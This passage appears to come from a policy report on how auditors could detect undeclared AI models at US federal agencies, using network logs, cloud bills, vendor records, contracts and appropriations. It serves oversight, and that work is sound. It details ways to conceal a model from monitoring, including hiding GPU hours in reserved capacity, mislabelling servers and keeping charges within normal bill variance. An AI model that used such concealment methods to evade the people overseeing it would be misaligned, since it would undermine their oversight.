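The scan results go into CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme. Tools on each agency's network report devices and their software to an agency dashboard, and CISA can query all the agency dashboards from a central one. This would be useful to an auditor because CISA is outside the agency under audit. But after a contractor installs the tools, the agency operates them, so CISA depends on what the agency's tools report.

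GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that CDM had helped agencies fix weaknesses but provided incomplete information. Of 23 large civilian agencies, 21 had not fully implemented the parts that cover network security and data protection. Officials at seven agencies said they had to correct poor data by hand, and CISA had not updated its guidance on cloud assets. OMB expects agencies to report at least 90% of government-issued equipment through CDM, so an agency with 10,000 devices could leave out 1,000 and still meet the target.

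### What agencies must log

A scan shows only what is on the network now, so an auditor needs logs to learn whether someone downloaded a model last spring. OMB's *M-21-31* (2021) set logging rules for agencies, with a series of levels they had to reach. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only three of 23 agencies had reached the required level by the August 2023 deadline, while 17 were still at the lowest. GAO recommended that 19 agencies meet the rules in full, and as of May 2026 none had given it enough evidence to close the recommendation.

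That month OMB withdrew the rules. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 2026) explains that storing vast quantities of logs had proved too expensive and impractical for most agencies. Agencies also needed costly new tools to make sense of the data, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). One analyst interviewed by CyberScoop questioned canceling the old memo before the new requirements were in place.

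Under the new rules, agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and the logs must show the source and destination addresses of network traffic. The memo's minimum list doesn't include name lookups, although CISA's more detailed guidance or an agency's own plan may add them. If a vendor uses a shared delivery network, the destination address may not be enough to identify the vendor without the name.

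Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reported that CISA published its guidance in August 2026. That made agencies' plans due by the end of November. Agencies must reach the first level around December and the third by the summer of 2027.

At the first level, at least 70% of the equipment in a system must be in a central inventory, and the agency must have the required logs for at least half of the inventoried equipment. An agency could therefore comply with logs from only 35% of the equipment. At the third level, both minimums are 90%, so the agency needs logs from at least 81%. First-level agencies need to keep logs for only six months, so there might no longer be a record of a model downloaded seven months ago.

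With good logs, a basic search for hidden AI would take little work. An auditor could list every machine that received more than, say, 30 gigabytes from one outside address in a month, and every machine that contacted a known AI service, then check which inventory entry explained each one. Most of the large transfers would be backups, software and scientific data. But OMB doesn't require such a search. Its memo mentions AI as a tool for attackers and as one that agencies may use to analyse their logs. Agencies must share logs with CISA and the FBI after a known or suspected security breach, but an official running an unlisted model on the agency's own server isn't clearly a breach.

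### Networks outside the rules

None of these orders covers national security systems. M-26-14 also exempts systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and CISA's directives exempt some of those systems. The exempt networks may still be monitored, but an outside auditor can't learn anything about them from CISA's dashboard or OMB's logging levels.

A recent search for banned equipment gives some idea of what looking for undeclared AI across such agencies would involve. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) examined how six departments with intelligence units, including Defense and Energy, looked for devices from certain companies linked to China. The Defense Department found three devices on its network and blocked their outside access. Energy found a few, and the other four departments reported none.

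Finding hidden AI would be harder, because these searchers knew which manufacturers they were looking for, while the server in case A may be an approved model from an approved supplier. Even with that advantage, all six departments combined several methods, and GAO noted that network scans may miss parts of a network, including classified parts. Some departments searched rooms in person, and some checked procurement records, which can show that an agency bought a machine even if it is on a network that the scans don't reach.

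## What cloud bills and vendor records reveal

In case B, the official rents GPUs from a cloud provider, so there is no server purchase for procurement records to show. The rental appears as a charge on the agency's monthly bill. The provider keeps its own copy of that bill, which the official can't edit.

### How a cloud bill works

A customer opens one or more accounts (Microsoft calls them subscriptions) with a provider. Large organisations usually have many, perhaps one for each office or project. Within an account, staff create resources such as servers, disks and databases, and the provider meters each in its own unit, such as hours for a server or gigabytes for a disk. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their machines, and sometimes charge for it, as *Governing Through the Cloud* notes. In case B, the provider may therefore have a record of the 140-gigabyte download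 even though the download never crossed the agency's network.

An itemised bill gives each resource's type, location and hours of use. Staff can add labels, usually called tags, such as a project name. The provider measures the hours but doesn't check the labels. If an official labelled a rented server with eight GPUs "website-backup", the bill would still list the eight GPUs.

Customers can also reserve machines in advance. *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges the normal rate for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it, and lists the unused hours on a separate line. At about $55 an hour, an eight-GPU server costs nearly $4,000 over a three-day weekend even if it does nothing, so the hours on a bill measure capacity rather than work.

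An official could hide an undeclared model by running it on capacity the agency has already reserved. Suppose an agency reserves an eight-GPU server for 720 hours and needs it for only 500. If the official runs a model during the other 220 hours, the charge for unused capacity falls by about $12,100 and the charge for running servers rises by the same amount. The total doesn't change, so an auditor would have to compare the separate lines on the bill.

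### Why the seller's copy is strong evidence

*Governing Through the Cloud* compares the kinds of data that providers hold about their customers. Customers can fake much of the information about who they are, but would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the record of which machines they rented and for how long, because the provider uses that record to bill them. The provider also has reason to keep the record accurate, since it loses money if it leaves out hours and risks a dispute with the agency's finance staff if it adds them.

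Rahman and Tajdari point out that someone who rents a cloud GPU controls the software running on it, but not the hardware or the provider's underlying system. If the provider collects readings of how busy the chips are, the official in case B can't falsify them at the source, though an administrator in case A might.

A cloud bill can't show what the GPUs were doing. A charge for 720 hours could come from a language model, a weather simulation or a server that someone forgot to switch off. The auditor has to find the purpose in the agency's own records.

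### Matching the bill to the agency's systems

An auditor could reconcile the two sets of records in six steps:

1. Ask every provider and reseller for a list of the accounts the agency pays for. Asking only the agency could miss an account that nobody mentions.
2. Get the itemised usage for each account from the provider, and check that the charges add up to what the agency paid.
3. Pick out the machines with GPUs and any charges for ready-made AI services.
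4. Match each one to a system on the agency's list of security authorizations, and then to an entry in the AI inventory.
5. Compare the billed hours with the hours that the declared work should need.
6. Ask the account's owner about whatever is left, and look up who created it.

In case B, this would leave a single item, such as an eight-GPU server labeled "test7" that was billed for 720 hours and has no inventory entry. The method would also catch a two-day rental that the weekly network scans missed, because the provider would still charge for 48 hours.

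The first step in tracing cloud spending is finding the contract, and it can be the hardest. Without the contract, an auditor may not know which company to ask for the bill. When the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration asked the IRS for its cloud contracts, the procurement office could produce them for only 24 of 67 cloud applications, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA*. The office gave up looking for the rest after two months because it lacked the resources.

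Undeclared AI deployments take longer to find when an agency's cloud buying is decentralised. The Department of Homeland Security's components used to make their own cloud deals. The department has since awarded AWS nearly $2.6 billion, which FedScoop describes as part of the department's first agency-wide cloud project. Under such a deal, an auditor could ask one provider for its records, though the department plans to add Oracle, Google and Microsoft.

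Government-wide contract data can't replace cloud bills. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) covers 24 large agencies but omits the amounts they committed to cloud contracts, because the federal procurement database was too imprecise. The database gives each contract a single code for its main product or service. Officials at 13 agencies said they had contracts that included cloud services under a non-cloud code, or other purchases under a cloud code. The government moved the data to a new website in February 2026 but kept the single code.

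Agencies' own data on cloud spending are probably better, and officials at nine agencies told GAO that they were. But 17 of the 24 agencies reported trouble managing or reporting cloud costs. Officials at the Interior Department said that each provider presented its cost data differently. An auditor would have to convert the bills to a common format before combining them.

Some agencies have begun to collect data that could help find undeclared AI, though their aim is to save money. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, tested better ways to manage cloud costs with seven agencies in 2023 and 2024. The Army used spending data to find idle machines and switch them off. The Office of Personnel Management introduced a policy for labelling cloud costs and reporting them to managers. Requiring every GPU server to be labelled with the name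 of its inventory entry would make unlabelled servers easy to find, but not falsely labelled ones.

GAO recommended that GSA extend these practices across the government and require agencies to report the benefits. GSA disagreed. GAO's inspector general recommended that GAO itself adopt procedures for managing its cloud costs, including alerts and reports.

### When one server disappears in the total

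Suppose the official in case B rents one server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs for thirty days, or 720 hours. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $41.528 an hour in its US regions, before an update due in October 2026. At that rate, the rental costs about $29,900. Renting without a reservation costs more. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* listed $55.04 an hour in April 2026, or about $39,600 for the thirty days.

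How visible that charge is depends on the size of the bill and how much it normally varies. If the bill usually moves up or down by a share *v*, a charge disappears in a monthly bill larger than

*charge ÷ v*.

If an agency's cloud spending normally varies by 5%, the $29,900 charge is hard to notice in the total once that spending exceeds about $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. The table shows the same calculation for other eight-GPU servers. GovCloud is AWS's separate set of data centres for government customers and others with strict security rules.

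| Server and type of rental | Price per hour | Cost for 720 hours | Monthly bill in which it equals 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s, reserved | $11.80 | $8,496 | $170,000 |
| H100s, reserved | $41.53 | $29,900 | $598,000 |
| H100s, without a reservation | $55.04 | $39,629 | $793,000 |
| B200s, reserved in GovCloud | $102.96 | $74,131 | $1,483,000 |

The cheapest server in the table has enough memory for the 140-gigabyte model, so an official who doesn't mind slower answers could run it for less than $8,500 a month.

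Most large agencies probably spend well above these levels. GSA has forecast that agencies will spend about $7 billion on rented computing infrastructure between 2023 and 2028, according to GAO. Spread evenly over five years and 24 agencies, that is about $4.9 million per agency per month, and the H100 server would add 0.6%. The server would be even harder to notice at Homeland Security. Even if the department spread its $2.6 billion AWS award over ten years, it would pay nearly $22 million a month, and the server would account for 0.14% of that.

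The charge could stand out at a small agency. It would be 8% of a monthly bill of about $374,000, the same percentage increase that a whistleblower reported at the National Labor Relations Board in 2025.

Normal variation may also be much larger than 5%. Commerce Department officials told GAO that costs were very uncertain in the first few years after a system moved to the cloud. The Defense Department cancelled the Air Force's $1.4 billion Cloud One contract, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* reported that the department-wide alternative makes it harder for users to know their costs in advance. If a bill varies by 20% during such a move, a monthly bill of only $150,000 is large enough to hide the H100 server.

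Price rises can also be mistaken for undeclared computing. Rojas reports that AWS raised the price of reserved GPU capacity by about 20% in July 2026. An agency that had been spending $150,000 a month on it would have paid $30,000 more a month for the same machines, about as much as a hidden server would cost. Comparing GPU hours instead of dollars avoids this problem.

The individual items on a bill are more useful than the total for finding an undeclared system. If an agency rents no other GPU servers, the one in case B stands out on the bill, whether the agency spends $100,000 a month or $100 million. An agency that rents hundreds would have to match each one to a declared system, but software could do most of the matching if the labels were reliable.

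### When the invoice shows only a fee

In case C, a contractor sends the agency's work to a vendor's model, so the agency has no itemised bill for GPUs. The records it does receive depend on how it buys the service.

An agency with a flat-fee licence pays the same amount however much it uses the model. GSA has been negotiating government-wide discounts under a programme called OneGov, and by January 2026 it had agreements with 19 software and cloud companies, according to GAO. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency. An invoice for $1 shows that an agency has access to a model, but not how much the agency uses it or why.

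Federal purchasing rules also encourage fixed prices. Officials at 10 agencies told GAO that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, has no suitable type of contract for services charged by use. The US Agency for International Development asked companies to quote prices for several levels of use to fit a variable service into a fixed-price contract. This makes an agency's budget more predictable, but its invoices contain less information about what it used.

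Resellers can remove more detail by combining several companies' services in one bill. Five agencies told GAO that they got better discounts from resellers and other intermediaries than from cloud providers. A reseller's invoices can still be detailed, as when the Air Force bought computing and storage under a reseller contract that required more than 400 separate line items. An agency that buys through a reseller may have no direct relationship with the cloud provider. Officials who bought this way said that would make it hard to get lists of software components. Usage records would probably be hard to get for the same reason.

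The vendor in case C will usually have better records than the agency. If it charges by the token, it has to count the tokens each account uses. Even if it charges a flat fee, it has reason to measure use so that it can enforce limits and plan how many chips it needs. However, the account belongs to the contractor. If the account used two billion tokens last month and the contractor has five clients, the vendor can confirm the total, but the contractor may be the only one who knows how much was for the agency.

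An agency could avoid this by requiring contractors to open a separate vendor account for its work and share the monthly token counts. Some agencies already have similar contract terms. Eight have standard clauses on their rights to metadata (data about data) that contractors use. The National Science Foundation's guidance includes clauses that would let its officials monitor a contractor's facilities, records and databases. Whether such a clause covers a subcontracted AI vendor's token counts would depend on its wording.

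When a department uses AI through a shared government platform, the vendor may see the whole department as one customer, and only the department's logs may show which office sent a prompt. The Defense Department opened such a platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini model.

### Models on classified networks

How much a vendor can see of a classified deployment depends on who runs the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that some cloud providers hold classified government data. A provider that rents out GPUs in a classified data centre still has to meter their use to charge for it, so it should have much the same billing records as it does elsewhere. An auditor would need the right security clearance and permission to read them.

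A company that supplies only the model may know much less. If the agency installs the weights on its own isolated network, the software cannot send usage data back to the company. The company would know that it delivered a model and what it charged, but it would need someone to export the agency's logs to learn how many prompts the agency sent.

### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

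*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that governments give cloud providers a formal role in overseeing AI, much like the role banks have in preventing money laundering. As record keepers, providers would store information about who rents large amounts of computing and hand it over when the law requires. As verifiers, they would compare what a customer declared it planned to run with how the machines behaved, ask questions if the two didn't match, and report suspected violations to the regulator. Providers could also cut off customers that broke the rules.

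Heim and colleagues' proposal is aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models. A scheme that applied only above the former reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover case B, or even case D if its cluster were in the cloud.

The threshold is so high partly to protect ordinary customers' privacy and spare them paperwork. That reason is weaker for government accounts. An agency has to declare its AI uses whatever their size, and it can authorise its providers to send usage records to an auditor. Providers also already collect the necessary data for billing, so the record-keeping half of the proposal would be fairly easy to apply to case B.

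Verification is harder. Later research has mostly focused on recognising training, including training that a customer splits among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 paper by Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators could detect such splitting. This requires each provider to recognise training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is meant to do that, but it would not help if the model in case B only answers questions.

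The classifier's sensitivity is adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to catch more of it. A cloud provider would probably prefer not to flag legitimate customers, so if providers do the checking, someone else should set the sensitivity.

### Would a vendor report its own customer?

A provider that reports a government agency could offend a very large customer and lose far more than the revenue from the hidden server. The H100 server in case B brings in about $359,000 a year, while Homeland Security's award to AWS is worth over 7,000 times as much.

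*Governing Through the Cloud* describes a related conflict of interest that arises when a cloud provider and an AI developer are the same company or close partners. Both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The paper suggests remedies including outside scrutiny, spot checks, whistleblower protection and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. In that discussion, however, the customer is a private company and the government receives the report. A government that wanted to hide its own model could also control the provider's contracts, and perhaps its operating licence.

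The seriousness of the objection depends on who is hiding the model. If one official acted alone, the agency's leaders would probably want to know, and the provider would be helping its customer by telling them. If the leaders ordered the deployment, the provider has much more reason to keep quiet. Even then, keeping quiet is easier than falsifying records, because to remove the server from its records the provider would have to give up the payment or charge for it under a false description, which could expose it to a fraud claim.

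Oversight should depend as little as possible on a provider's willingness to accuse anyone. A contract could require every provider to send the itemised bill for every government account directly to an auditor each month. The provider would not have to decide what looked suspicious, and no agency could take the delivery as an accusation. Vendor employees might still notice things that never appear on a bill, such as an unusual request for technical help. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI. These methods could be especially useful in case C, where the agency's invoice may show only a fee.

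## Tracing appropriations and contracts

Congress has to provide money before an agency can pay for a server, a cloud account or a contractor's services. The money then passes through several offices on its way to a company, and each keeps records. An official who leaves a model out of the AI inventory usually controls few of those records.

### How a dollar reaches a vendor

Suppose the agency in case A buys its eight-GPU server for $300,000. The money begins as an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend up to a certain amount for a given purpose, usually within a fixed period. OMB then apportions the money, releasing it in portions, often by quarter or project, so that the agency doesn't run out early. A 2022 law requires OMB to publish its apportionments. OMB took down the website where it published them in March 2025 and restored it that summer after losing in court.

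The agency divides its share among its offices. When a contracting officer (an employee with written authority to sign contracts for the government) orders the server, the agency records an obligation of $300,000 and reports the contract to the government-wide procurement database. The company delivers the server and sends an invoice, an employee confirms the delivery, and a certifying officer approves the payment. Certifying officers can be personally liable for payments they should not have approved, so they have good reason to check the paperwork. At most civilian agencies, the Treasury then sends the money.

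| Step | Main record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | The law and the committee reports that explain it | Congress, the Treasury |
| Apportionment | A schedule of amounts and conditions | OMB, the agency |
| Obligation | The signed contract and an entry in the accounts | The agency, the company |
| Contract report | Company, amount, date and a code for the main purchase | The government-wide database |
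| Invoice | A bill and a confirmation of delivery | The company, the agency |
| Payment | Payee, amount and date | The Treasury, the company's bank |

The official in case A could not remove the purchase from the Treasury's records or the company's, which are held separately. But these records show only that the agency bought a server, so the auditor would have to use other sources to find out what runs on it.

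Small purchases leave less of a public record. Agencies generally do not have to report card purchases of up to $15,000 to the procurement database. A reserved server with eight older GPUs, at about $8,500 a month, would fit under that limit. Paying for it by card every month would probably break the rule against splitting a purchase to stay below the limit, but an auditor would need card statements from the agency or the bank to notice. The public database also leaves out classified contracts and shows Defense Department contracts only after 90 days.

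### Rules on purpose and amount

Agencies may spend an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. Congress doesn't have to list every item. GAO generally accepts an expense if it reasonably helps to carry out the appropriation's purpose, no law forbids it and no other appropriation covers it. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated or OMB has apportioned, or to commit money before Congress has provided it.

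An undeclared model would not necessarily break either rule. If the official in case A paid for the server from the office's technology budget and used it to draft agency letters, the spending would probably be lawful, even though omitting the model from the inventory was not. Paying for the server from a disaster-relief fund would break the purpose rule. The agency could often correct this by charging the right account, but if that account had too little money left, the agency would also have broken the Antideficiency Act.

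An agency that violates the Act must report the violation to the president and Congress and send GAO a copy of the report. It can suspend or dismiss the officials responsible. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although no one appears ever to have been convicted.

GAO can investigate the spending, publish a legal decision and report a violation that the agency has not reported. It cannot prosecute anyone or make the agency accept its reading of the law. In 2014 GAO decided that the Defense Department had broken the Act by spending about $988,400 to move five prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar without giving Congress the required notice. The department maintained that the transfer was lawful, and nobody was prosecuted. GAO can sue when the executive branch unlawfully withholds money that Congress told it to spend, but not when an agency spends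 money on the wrong thing.

GAO knew which payments to examine because the prisoner transfer was in the news, but someone looking for a hidden model would first have to find the payments for it.

### Why AI is hard to find in a budget

Congress mostly appropriates money by function. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides military spending into areas such as personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, and research and development. An AI project can draw on several of these. For example, it can use research money to develop a model, procurement money to buy servers and operating funds to pay for a chatbot subscription.

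Agencies also classify their spending by what they buy, using government-wide categories such as travel, equipment and contractual services. The server in case A counts as equipment, along with furniture and vehicles. The contractor's work in case C counts as a contractual service, and that category doesn't show whether people or a model did it.

By January 2023, NASA had published an inventory with more AI uses than any other federal agency's, but it could not say definitively how much it spent on AI, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). Its financial system had no category for AI, and the money was usually part of a larger project's budget. NASA also had three definitions of AI, and staff told the inspectors that they relied on their own understanding of the term when reporting AI use. The inspector general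 recommended adopting a single definition and creating a way to track spending on the uses in the inventory.

A 2019 executive order required agencies to estimate their annual AI budgets. To do this, NASA had to ask the people who used AI, as it did for its inventory. The estimate therefore isn't an independent check on the inventory, because someone who leaves a model out of the inventory can also leave it out of the estimate.

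In March 2026, GAO found a similar problem at the IRS, where several bodies oversaw individual AI uses but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. An auditor who wanted the agency's total AI spending would therefore have had no obvious office to ask.

Congress sometimes sets money aside for AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that a 2025 budget law provided about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government. An auditor can follow that money from the law to the contracts, but an official hiding a model would have little reason to pay for it with those funds.

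### What GAO learned from 13 purchases

For the same review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. The agencies paid for them through 44 contracts and other agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025.

At the civilian agencies, GAO started mainly from AI inventories and news reports, then asked officials whether each use had a contract behind it. At the Defense Department, it chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It did not search spending records to find the acquisitions. This approach suited a study of how agencies buy AI, but an auditor looking for undeclared AI has to start from contracts and trace them to models. GAO's sample was also small and deliberately varied, so it can't show how common any practice is.

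Some AI purchases would be hard to recognise from a contract's title. GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested. AI may not have been part of the contract when GSA was planning it. A vendor could also add a model to software that an agency has used for years, and if the price stays the same, the addition creates no new spending obligation.

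Most of the contracts and agreements were for services, and most of the licences were for software that the vendor runs and the agency uses on demand. Such purchases appear in records as subscriptions or fees. An auditor searching for GPU purchases would miss them because the vendor supplies the computing.

Agencies can also buy AI outside the usual purchasing rules. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed "other transaction agreements" worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements attract companies that don't want to follow the government's usual accounting rules, but they may omit the standard clauses that let officials examine a contractor's costs. GAO has warned that they can reduce accountability and transparency. The Air Force used a different arrangement, supporting the development of a chatbot similar to ChatGPT through a non-profit intermediary,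 the Wright Brothers Institute.

A contract's price is a poor guide to how much computing an agency is buying. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, these four and the Commerce Department, said AI costs were hard to understand. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for a combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Under GSA's 2025 deal, an agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. That $1 contract could involve far more computing than the software licence for one vehicle.

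Agencies could make AI easier to trace by putting the number of the relevant inventory entry in each contract and invoice, which would link each declared model to its funding. A contract for GPUs or AI services without a number would then be worth questioning. However, an official could still describe an AI purchase only as "software support".

GAO made a narrower recommendation, asking the four agencies to require staff to record what they learned from AI purchases, such as which contract terms worked. All four agreed. These records could eventually help an auditor learn how vendors describe and price AI.

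### What defence budgets count as AI

The Defense Department is exempt from the civilian inventory rules, but it has tried to build a list of its AI projects from budget documents. GAO reported in February 2022 that the first attempt found 685 projects, 602 funded with research money and 83 with procurement money. The list left out classified projects and everything funded from operation and maintenance accounts, because the documents justifying those budgets were not machine-readable.

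Those are large gaps in a search for a hidden model, because agencies often pay for subscriptions and other services from operating funds. The Defense Department can also use these funds for equipment below a cost limit, which Congress raised to $350,000 for 2023. A $300,000 server could therefore have been missing from this list without anyone trying to hide it.

The department could not calculate its total AI spending, even for the projects it found. A budget document might name a project without specifying how much of its cost was for AI or what the AI would do. In a separate review, GAO found that none of nine military AI strategies and plans fully described the resources needed, and four did not describe them at all.

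GAO recommended a high-level plan or roadmap for preparing the department's AI inventory and budget data. It later closed the recommendation because the department had given OMB a roadmap for recording its AI investments, though the roadmap did not itself record spending. By February 2026 the department was reporting 378 AI use cases, according to GAO. Use cases and budget projects are different units, so this figure doesn't show that the department had stopped 300 projects since 2021. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

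Published totals for military AI spending also depend on what they include. *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, from the market-research service GovWin IQ, put the 2025 request at $20.9 billion. It counted the whole cost of any programme that used AI, even in part. A $100 million aircraft project with $1 million of AI would add $100 million to the total.

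Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reported that the Department of Defense gave autonomy its own budget category for the first time in its 2026 request and sought $13.4 billion for it. But $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. A language model on an office server would probably not appear in such a category.

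The 2027 request contained several large AI-related figures:

| Heading | Amount requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, a new programme | $4.2 billion |
| AI supercomputers and the computing infrastructure to support them | Nearly $30 billion |
| Next Generation Technology and Autonomy | $102.5 billion |

The figures come, respectively, from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The figures may overlap, so an auditor should not add them together.

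A request also has to become law before anyone can spend the money. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, explains that the request combined regular appropriations with money that Congress would have to approve through a separate process called reconciliation. All $4.2 billion for the new programme depended on reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* then moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests, for a range of military needs, into the regular defence bill. An auditor comparing only the headings in the request and the final law could mistake this move for a cut in one place and new spending in another.

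### Money that the public cannot trace

The regular defence bill also funds the intelligence agencies. Congressional committees put the details of secret programmes in classified annexes, which members of Congress and staff with the right clearance can read. Public documents sometimes show which programmes have classified details. For example, the Department of War ends its description of a $17.5 billion request for missile defence by saying that more details are available at a higher classification.

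A classified programme still has an appropriation, obligations and payments, recorded in restricted systems. An auditor with clearance and permission could follow these records much as in case A. But few people can read the classified annexes, and those who can have a great deal to cover. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2024. A $300,000 server would be 0.0004% of that, far too small to have its own budget line.

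Certificate-only funds leave far fewer records to trace. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the agency's director spend money for confidential, extraordinary or emergency purposes and account for it just by signing a certificate. Legally, the certificate replaces the usual supporting papers, such as the invoice and the confirmation of delivery. The secretary of defense and a few other officials have similar powers over smaller funds.

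If a director used such a fund to buy GPUs, the certificate might give only the amount. The agency may keep fuller internal records, but an outside auditor who had only the certificate could not tell a server from a payment to an informant. Often the purchase would not count as an undeclared deployment, because Congress exempted the intelligence agencies from the inventory. Few civilian agencies have such funds, so this is an unlikely way to pay for any of the four test cases.

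### A headquarters and four billion dollars

Large sums can escape notice in a secret budget. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates American spy satellites, and the government did not acknowledge that it existed until 1992. In August 1994, when construction was already well advanced, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee revealed that the office was building a headquarters near Dulles airport, outside Washington, at a cost of more than $300 million.

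Congress had appropriated the money, but the office had included it in its general budget instead of presenting the building as a separate new project. Senators said their committee had not been properly told the full cost. A joint review by the CIA and the Defense Department found no intent to mislead Congress but criticised how the office had presented the project.

The building led to closer scrutiny of the office's finances. In September 1995 the Washington Post reported that the office had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without telling the CIA, the Pentagon or Congress. By May 1996 the New York Times had put the total at about $4 billion. The office had received money for satellite programmes faster than it spent it, and had kept its accounts in several separate systems. The director of central intelligence and the secretary of defense removed its two top officials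 that year.

People with access to classified budgets discovered the building and the surplus several years after the funding began. The public could not have found either in a published budget. The committees had been approving the office's budgets throughout, so access alone was not enough. Someone also had to ask what a general budget item was paying for and compare the money provided with the money spent.

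A hidden model would be much harder to find this way. The headquarters cost about 1,000 times as much as the server in case A, and the surplus was more than 13,000 times the server's cost. The building was also visible from the road.

### A spyware contract under a false name

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, on a trade blacklist. Five days later, Cleopatra Holdings, a front company acting for the US government, signed a contract with NSO's American affiliate for Landmark, a tool that can locate a mobile phone without its owner's knowledge. Mark Mazzetti and Ronen Bergman reported the deal in the New York Times in April 2023. Cleopatra was a front for Riva Networks, a New Jersey contractor whose representative signed the contract under a false name.

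The reporters obtained a copy of the contract about 17 months after it was signed. White House officials said they had not known about it, and the FBI tried to find out which agency was involved. In July 2023 the Times reported that the agency was the FBI itself. The bureau had hired Riva to help locate fugitives in Mexico. The FBI said Riva had used NSO's tool without the bureau's knowledge, and that it ended the contract when it found out.

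This is close to case C, in which a contractor sends an agency's work to a vendor's model. The FBI's payment records would show money going to Riva but not Riva's payment to NSO. To follow the money further, an auditor would need the contractor's own accounts, or a contract requiring it to name the tools it used.

Federal rules require many contractors to report their larger subcontracts, but this requirement generally excludes supplies that benefit several contracts and costs that a company treats as overhead. A contractor that pays for one AI subscription and uses it for five clients may therefore have nothing to report.

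If the FBI's account is right, the bureau did not deliberately conceal its use of the tool. It first had to find out which part of the government was responsible, which took months even with a copy of the contract. An auditor looking for an undeclared model would usually start with less information.

### When a run costs almost nothing extra

An agency can run a new model on a server it already owns without signing a new contract. If the official in case A downloads free weights onto a machine the agency bought two years ago, the agency records no new obligation, invoice or payment for the model. Running the server at full load for thirty days uses about 7,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, including cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $720, which the agency would pay as part of its ordinary electricity bill.

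If the official never entered the server in the chip register, an auditor could still find it by searching old contracts and invoices for GPU servers and checking whether each one is on the register. This would work best for machines the agency bought on their own, because a server supplied under a larger contract for running a data centre might never have been listed separately.

Case D should leave a much clearer trail. At $300,000 each, the 125 servers in its cluster would cost $37.5 million, excluding the network, storage and cooling. At a civilian agency, a purchase of that size would normally involve budget staff, contracting officers and perhaps several competing companies. The agency would also pay for maintenance and, at the same electricity rate, about $90,000 a month for power.

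Even so, these records would mostly show that the cluster exists, not that it was used for training. If the agency bought the machines for weather forecasting and the team later used them to train an undeclared model, the contract would still accurately describe a weather computer. The auditor would know where to find 1,000 GPUs but would need the scheduler's log or a power meter to find out what they were being used for.

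## What auditors may demand and what they receive

Auditors can use a scheduler's log or a meter reading to find a hidden model only if they can get those records. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, and the inspectors general inside the agencies have broad legal rights to agency records. Since 2025, however, several agencies have refused GAO's requests, and President Trump has dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general.

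### GAO's route to a record

GAO's main power comes from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Agencies must give GAO's head, the comptroller general, the information GAO needs about their activities, organisation and financial transactions, and GAO may inspect their records to get it. The section has no general exception for classified records. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as agency staff.

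If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the comptroller general can take three steps:

1. Write to the agency's head, stating GAO's authority and its reason for asking. The head has 20 days to describe the withheld record and explain the refusal.
2. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, report the refusal to the president, the OMB director, the attorney general, the agency's head and Congress.
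3. After another 20 days, sue in the federal district court in Washington. A judge can order the agency's head to produce the record and punish disobedience as contempt of court.

These steps take at least 40 days, and a lawsuit could take years and still fail. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to sue. In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to require courts to recognise GAO's authority to obtain records, including by suing.

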